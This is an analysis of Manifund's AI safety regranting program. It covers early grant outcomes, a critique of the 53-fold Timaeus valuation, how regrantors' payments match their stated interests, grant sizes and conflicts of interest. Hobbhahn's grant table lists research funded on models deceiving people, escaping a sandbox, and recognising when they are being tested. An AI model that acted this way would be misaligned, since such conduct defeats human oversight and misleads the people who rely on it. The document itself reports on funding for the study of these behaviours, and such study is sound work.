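Relying on this source of money has its own risk. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins its list of questions with the chance that the leading AI companies lose most of their value within two years. Chen suspected that several major AI safety funders and AI company employees were heavily exposed to such a crash. He wrote the questions in October, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market by the time he published them in late November.

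Manifund does not appear to have announced a 2026 cohort by early December, but regrantors still gave roughly another half a million dollars between July and November. Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch also became the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai, a separate $1 million grant round that Manifund helps administer.

### What became of the early grants

When Manifund asked donors for money in 2026, it listed successes from its first grants. The table covers the 2023 grants on that list, which also included the WMDP benchmark.

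| Grant | Regrantors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, $335,000 | Hume, Hubinger, Abramovitch | Grew from 8 people to about 40, built early evals for scheming, and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release |
| Timaeus, $143,000 | Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg, Abramovitch | Merged into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million |
| ChinaTalk, $38,000 | Becker, Hubinger | Grew from a part-time newsletter and podcast to five full-time staff, and covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek early |
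| Joseph Bloom, $25,000 | Abramovitch | Released SAE Lens, a widely used interpretability tool, and now leads model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Rob Long, $7,200 | Becker | Founded Eleos AI, which raised over $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 |
| Neuronpedia, $2,500 | Chen | Dropped its plan for a game and built interpretability software that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |

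To choose these cases, Manifund asked an AI tool to rank its past grants by how well they had turned out, then featured the top five and the eighth. A random sample would include more projects like the literature review that Gleave funded, which its author called a failure.

The money also mattered more in some cases than in others, and the program's most distinctive successes seem to have been among its smallest grants. Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere, which is why Manifund finds that grant less exciting. The case for funding Long, an expert on AI consciousness, is stronger. He was unsure whether even to ask for a desk, a little engineering help and access to models, and Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. Neuronpedia had no other funding when Chen supported it, and ChinaTalk had no other outside funding.

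### Did the Timaeus grant repay the whole program?

Manifund makes its boldest claim about Timaeus. In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), it treats the grant as if it had been an investment in a start-up, and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That would exceed the $5.2 million Manifund gives as its entire regranting budget to date. The calculation has four steps:

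1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
2. Resolution received $160 million in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the funder previously called Open Philanthropy. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million.
3. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives about 53.
4. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives about $7.6 million.

Manifund used its judgment in giving Timaeus 20% of the credit for Resolution. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and about half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but Manifund set Timaeus's share well below half in case Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, deserves much of the credit. The claim that the grant repaid the program holds if Timaeus deserves at least 14%.

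For this imaginary investment, Manifund also treats all the donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its "impact equity" every year. The second assumption allows Manifund to use money raised as a stand-in for value. For example, if a start-up sells a tenth of itself for $1 million one year and another tenth for $10 million later, its value has grown tenfold.

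But selling new shares also shrinks earlier investors' stakes, and Manifund leaves this out. Timaeus raised more money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold 20% of itself in each of those years, the 2023 investors would have kept 51% of their original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The table shows what the $143,000 would then be worth.

| Credit given to Timaeus | Manifund's method | With 20% sold in each later year |
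|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

With Manifund's own 20% credit, the stake repays the program only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% of itself in each later year. Early investors in a real start-up could easily be diluted more than that.

Money raised is also a weak measure of a charity's value. The $160 million reflects what one funder expects Resolution to achieve, and Resolution hasn't spent most of it yet. Total AI safety funding grew very quickly in 2026, so part of the 53-fold increase is due to funders having more to give. And nobody could sell the stake, so Manifund couldn't use the $7.6 million to fund other projects.

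The calculation also credits early donors with growth that might have happened without them. Richardson thought in 2025 that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. The regrantors more clearly helped it start sooner, since Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said that their money was its first research funding and let the team begin months earlier. He was also fairly sure that their public support helped Timaeus win its later grants.

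## Did regrantors fund what their pages said?

Regrantors varied in how closely their grants matched their pages. Perez's grants nearly all fit his stated interests, and about half of Hobbhahn's money went to the subjects he names. Larsen spent his whole budget without clearly funding anything listed on his page. Manifund has no official restrictions on causes, so none of them broke a rule.

A reader can check a regrantor's statement by sorting each payment as fitting, doubtful or outside it, then adding up the dollars in each group. Project titles can mislead, so it helps to read the grant comments too. Refunds are hard to spot because a returned grant appears in the payment record as an ordinary donation to the regrantor. An incoming sum that exactly matches an earlier grant is probably a refund.

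The table covers four regrantors who state their interests and have made enough grants for a comparison. Leech's figures run to June 2026, and the others' run to late November or early December.

| Regrantor | Granted | Fits | Doubtful | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | $150,000 | $136,685 | $13,315 | $0 |
| Hobbhahn | $87,500 | $39,000 | $8,500 | $40,000 |
| Leech | about $167,500 | $42,000 | $18,000 | $107,500 |
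| Larsen | $100,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

Perez's high score is the least informative because his statement covers anything that makes AI go well, which could include almost any AI project. He gave $100,000 to Forethought, $26,685 to a project on aligning AI with the interests of nonhumans, and $10,000 to Transluce, which researches ways to oversee AI systems. The doubtful match is his grant for getting more countries to adopt synthesis screening, in which companies check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Screening protects people from engineered pathogens whether or not anyone used AI to design them.

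### Hobbhahn's grants, one by one

Hobbhahn asks for evals and scheming research, which makes it easier to check whether his payments match what he asked for. These are all the payments he had made by November 28, 2026.

| Date | Grant | Amount | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "Split Personality Training" | $2,000 | Doubtful |
| June 2025 | Demonstration of a model deceiving people and escaping a sandbox | $3,000 | Scheming |
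| August 2025 | Tools and model organisms for studying whether models' written reasoning is faithful | $3,000 | Scheming |
| August 2025 | Software for Inspect, the evals framework | $10,000 | Evals |
| August 2025 | Comparing measures of whether models know they are being tested | $3,000 | Evals |
| September 2025 | More software for Inspect | $10,000 | Evals |
| October 2025 | Inspect Evals, a collection of tests | $10,000 | Evals |
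| December 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $25,000 | Outside |
| May 2026 | "Awareness-conditioned emergent misalignment" | $6,500 | Doubtful |
| June 2026 | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $10,000 | Outside |
| November 2026 | Three films about AI risk | $5,000 | Outside |

The two doubtful projects are probably related to scheming, but their titles aren't enough to confirm it. Projects on evals or scheming received $47,500, or 54% of the total, if both are counted, and 45% if neither is.

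His first seven grants, worth $41,000, plausibly fit his statement. Of the $46,500 he granted from December 2025 on, only the $6,500 for emergent misalignment might fit. He acknowledged the change, writing that Lightcone was "not in the category of things I wanted to fund". He gave Lightcone about half of his remaining money because he and the researchers he mentors at MATS liked Lightcone's event venue, Lighthaven, though he thought institutional donors should be paying for it. He supported Tarbell because its journalists had asked him better questions and made fewer factual errors than their senior colleagues.

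Tarbell probably returned its grants from Hobbhahn and Kidd. Cillian Crosson, who heads Tarbell, sent Hobbhahn $10,000 around early October 2026. Kidd had also given Tarbell $10,000, and he received the same amount from an unnamed account at about the same time. Without the Tarbell grant, Hobbhahn's total falls to $77,500, and the share for evals and scheming rises to 61%. Hobbhahn also received $2,000 from another user in the spring, but it is unclear whether that was a refund.

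### Larsen and Leech chose different work

Larsen asks for early-career governance people, think tanks, transparency measures and treaty work. He gave $40,000 to research on acausal interactions, in which agents that cannot affect each other still make decisions based on predictions of what the other will do. He gave another $40,000 to an independent researcher trying to solve alignment through "standalone world-models", and $10,000 each to Lightcone and AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI. AI Digest is the only one of these grants that might fit his list, since good explainers could help governments understand AI, but he praised it mainly for observing AI agents at work outside benchmarks.

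Larsen thought the acausal work had a fair chance of making no progress and might even do harm, and that the world-models agenda most likely wouldn't matter in the end. He funded both research projects because he trusted the people and thought larger funders would not fund them. These reasons are coherent, but an applicant could not have guessed them from his statement.

Kidd gave $10,000 to a persuasion campaign for a US-China AI treaty, a subject close to Larsen's request. Kidd also gave $17,000 in the 2025 cycle to two other projects that appear to be about governance, judging by their titles on Manifund's dashboard. Thiergart, who asked for technical governance work, made no grants.

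Leech's result depends mostly on one grant. In August 2025 he gave $97,000, in two payments, to develop a feature film about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of society's work. He admired the filmmakers' art and could vouch that their AI-assisted methods cost less than a tenth as much as traditional production. The film fits his stated interests (technical alignment, control, security, macrostrategy and coordination) only if "coordination" includes warning the public. Counting the film raises the share of his money that could fit those interests from 36% to 94%.

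The grants that most clearly matched Leech's statement were $25,000 to PIBBSS (a program that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety), $10,000 for research on training virtues into models, and $7,000 for an interpretability project. None of his grants is plainly for control or security. The available version of his statement is from two months before the film grant, so he may have changed it since.

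Abramovitch is harder to assess because his statement is mostly about judging people. He does say he prefers direct work to promotion, but about $41,000 of the $95,000 he gave in the 2025 cycle went to media: a YouTube channel on progress, videos about free speech in the UK, an AI risk documentary and Tarbell. His largest grant, $24,000 for research on isolating dangerous weapons knowledge inside language models, fits that preference better.

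### Kidd's eight requests

By November 4, 2026, Kidd had made 78 payments totaling $491,705. His general priorities are broad enough to cover most of them, so his specific requests are a better test.

| Request | Closest grants | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety PhDs | $500 for graduate school application fees | No |
| PhD advisory service | None | No |
| Critical examination of macrostrategy | Forethought, $5,000; the *AI 2027* team, $5,000 | Partial |
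| Developing "Connectors" | PIBBSS, $25,000 | Yes |
| Workspaces in other AI hubs | Sydney AI Safety Hub, $5,167 | Yes |
| Start-up incubators | Catalyze Impact's pilot, $15,000 | Yes |
| Expert consensus on macrostrategy | None | No |
| New non-profits | Timaeus, $20,000; Transluce, $10,000; Evitable, $5,000 | Yes |

The clear matches total about $80,000, or 16% of his grants. Even that figure overstates how much the requests guided him. The oldest available copy of the list is from January 2025, after he had funded Catalyze, PIBBSS and Timaeus. The list now includes Catalyze as an example of an incubator and Timaeus as an example of a new non-profit, so he may have based some requests on projects he had already funded. Since the date of that copy, he has granted about $279,000, of which roughly $20,000 clearly matches a request.

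Cost explains part of this. Kidd's average payment is about $6,300, far less than a year of a PhD costs. When he funds something on his list, he tends to pay for the first few months and hope that a larger funder takes over. He calculated that his grant to Catalyze would cover three months, and his Sydney grant paid for two months of office space. He thought a full year in Sydney would also be cheap at $30,000, but he left funding it to someone else.

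His largest grant, $39,000 for an online AI safety textbook, fits his interest in growing the field but none of the eight requests. Another large grant, for $20,000, appears only as "Project deleted" in the November 2026 copy, but a copy from April 2025 gives its title, "AI Policy Breakthroughs — Empowering Insiders". A count based only on the newer copy would miss this governance grant.

### What Nanda and Becker's payments reveal

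Nanda names no funding interests, so his grants can only be compared with each other. In the year after his first $250,000 deposit in 2024, he granted about $118,000. Of that, $70,000 went to three projects on sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people may be able to understand. About 84% of the total went to technical research, much of it close to his own.

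In the 2025 cycle he granted about $449,000, of which $310,000 went to three recipients: Forethought ($200,000), a blogging fellowship run by Asterisk ($60,000) and a project on philanthropic advising ($50,000). He gave technical research slightly more money than before, about $106,000 compared with $99,000, but its share fell to about a quarter because his budget was much larger and he spent most of it on strategy, writing and advice. After the cycle ended, he made two more grants, totaling $20,400, both for interpretability.

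Two projects probably returned the grants he gave them in 2025. In about August 2026, other users sent him $18,500 and $10,500, the exact amounts he had given to a project on statistical modeling of AI capabilities and to one called "Systems that 'give a damn'". He also started the cycle with about $133,000 unspent from the previous budget. Without that money, he could not have given as much as he did.

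Becker also names no funding interest, and his grants grew even faster. His 15 payments in 2023 and early 2024 averaged $3,500, and none exceeded $10,000. His 11 payments in the 2025 cycle averaged almost $32,000. They included about $150,000 to Lyptus Research, $72,000 to AI Digest and $41,000 for a study of AI systems' hacking abilities. His job is a better guide to these grants than his one-line statement. He works at METR, which runs evals, and said his own work made him excited about testing AI "in the wild".

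Ngo sees promise in theory and agent foundations, but $100,000 of the $120,000 he granted went to Apart Research, which trains people through hands-on research. He thought a culture of experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach.

### Were the grants small, local and early?

Manifund advised its 2025 regrantors to fund people they knew, move quickly and usually give $5,000 to $50,000. Of the 146 grants in the cycle, 82 were under $10,000, and the median was a little over $6,000.

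Those 82 small grants add up to about $255,000, or 13% of the $1.98 million total. Six payments above $50,000 make up $645,000, about a third. Eight projects received $1.11 million, or 56%.

| Project | Total | Regrantors | A reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Its strategy research had influenced Perez's own work |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | Becker thought its leader was exceptionally competent |
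| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | The usual funders are reluctant to support it |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Ngo liked its hands-on approach |
| Gradual disempowerment film | $100,000 | 2 | Leech admired the team and its low costs |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | It observes AI agents outside benchmarks |
| Acausal research | $80,000 | 3 | Larsen trusted the team and thought few would fund it |
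| Asterisk blogging fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | Nanda thought other funders had missed it |

Funding Forethought was the clearest departure from Manifund's advice. Manifund warned that large funders probably already know about organizations that have raised $1 million or more. Forethought reported in its application that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, and two large funders, Longview and Coefficient Giving, had recommended it to donors. Nanda had asked it to apply anyway. Bates thought Forethought was still somewhat short of money, and it planned to hire at least three researchers, or more if funding allowed.

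A reasonable defense of the grant is that five regrantors chose Forethought. Richardson had written that he would be happier about large grants if several regrantors contributed, because that is further evidence of quality. But Manifund's *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues for part-time grantmakers largely on the grounds that they notice opportunities professionals miss. Professionals had already noticed Forethought, so the grant does little to support that argument, however good the research is.

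Lyptus is a better example of what Manifund wanted, even though its $150,000 grant was three times the top of the suggested range. It was a new group that needed bridge funding, and Becker relied heavily on colleagues who knew its work. The film and the acausal research were also unlikely to attract a conventional funder. Several of the large grants therefore fit the advice to look where others don't, though they exceeded the suggested size.

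### Why the money goes elsewhere

Regrantors can only fund projects that exist. The payment record would look the same whether nobody proposed a PhD advisory service to Kidd or he turned down several bad proposals for one.

They also try to avoid paying for what larger funders would cover. Kidd thought CAIS was great, but he once held off on funding it to look first for projects that larger funders were less likely to support. He funded PIBBSS partly because those funders had moved away from the kind of basic research it does. Leech funded the virtue project after the usual funders had rejected it. These gaps change as other funders change their minds, so a regrantor who responds to them will gradually make grants that differ from what they once said they wanted to fund.

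Budgets also affect what regrantors fund. Kidd justified the $39,000 textbook grant by comparing it to a $7,800 grant from the year before, when he had a fifth as much to give. Regrantors with money left over have a reason to make a final grant rather than wait for an ideal applicant. Larsen gave his last $10,000 to the acausal project because fewer people had donated than he expected. Perez's last two grants, $26,685 and $13,315, add up to the $40,000 he had left.

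By contrast, Hobbhahn still had about $24,500 to spend in late November 2026, so his current percentage isn't final. If he spends it all on scheming research, the share of his spending that goes to evals and scheming will rise to about 71%, assuming the Tarbell money was a refund and both doubtful grants count.

### Conflicts of interest

Manifund wants regrantors to use their personal networks, which makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. Kidd disclosed several for his grant to Catalyze. He was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, one of its founders had been through MATS, and he expected other MATS alumni to join the incubator. Funders might judge MATS by the organizations its alumni start. Catalyze also wanted to use a London office that he had co-founded and whose board he sat on. He was also an unpaid adviser to the group behind the Sydney hub and a training course he funded for $14,901.

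He took extra precautions with a proposal to measure the impact of AI safety organizations. The results could affect MATS and, since he had funded some of the field's projects, whether he remained a regrantor. He offered only part of the money and asked the researcher to publish the key results in a database where others could look for discrepancies.

Regrantors also fund MATS. Kidd's page shows $290,323 in donations to the program, including the $150,000 from Hume, separate from his regranting budget. Hubinger also gave to MATS, and Manifund later said it was less excited by that grant than by his grants to researchers he had mentored there. Funding people they have mentored is another conflict of interest for regrantors. Nanda gave $19,200 to a project titled "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which appears to be by people he was mentoring. Kidd disclosed that Timaeus's founder had been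 a MATS scholar but didn't think this counted as a conflict.

Lightcone is the largest case in the 2025 cycle. Larsen gave $10,000 of its $135,000, and Mangla gave $50,000. Both worked at the AI Futures Project, which pays Lightcone for work on its publications and website. They disclosed the relationship and said the grants were not payment for services. Mangla added that working with Lightcone had made her think more highly of it and had probably influenced her decision.
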